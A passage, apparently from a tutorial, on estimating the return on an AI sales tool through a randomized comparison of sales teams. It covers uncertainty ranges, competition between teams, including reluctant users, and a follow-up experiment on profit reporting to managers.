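($24,000 − $20,000) ÷ $20,000 = 20%

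Without a comparison group, the company would probably have credited the tool with the whole $200,000. It would then have calculated a profit of $60,000 and an ROI of 200%, ten times the better estimate.

Even 100 teams leave a lot of uncertainty. If the change in a team's revenue from one year to the next typically differs from the average by about $150,000, the standard error of the $80,000 estimate is $30,000. The 95% range is roughly $20,000 to $140,000 of extra revenue, or an ROI of minus 70% to 110%. The tool very probably raised revenue, but it may not have paid for itself. Testing it on individual salespeople would give the company more results to compare, although colleagues might share the tool's suggestions and so hide some of its effect.

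The comparison would also be misleading if the teams competed for the same customers. If the teams with the tool each took $40,000 of business from teams without it, the difference would still be $80,000, but the company would have gained nothing. Giving each team its own region would prevent most of this competition. The calculation also needs to include all 50 teams, even those that hardly used the tool. Otherwise it would compare keen teams in one group with a mixture of keen and reluctant teams in the other.

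With a small change, the company could test growth measurement itself. It could give every team the same AI budget and let team managers choose which tools to keep. Half of the managers, again chosen at random, would get a monthly report on the hours each tool saved. The other half would get the same report plus the profit each tool brought in from customers. After a year, the finance department would calculate every team's profit in the same way. If the teams whose managers saw the profit figures had earned more, the likely reason would be that those managers had chosen better tools.
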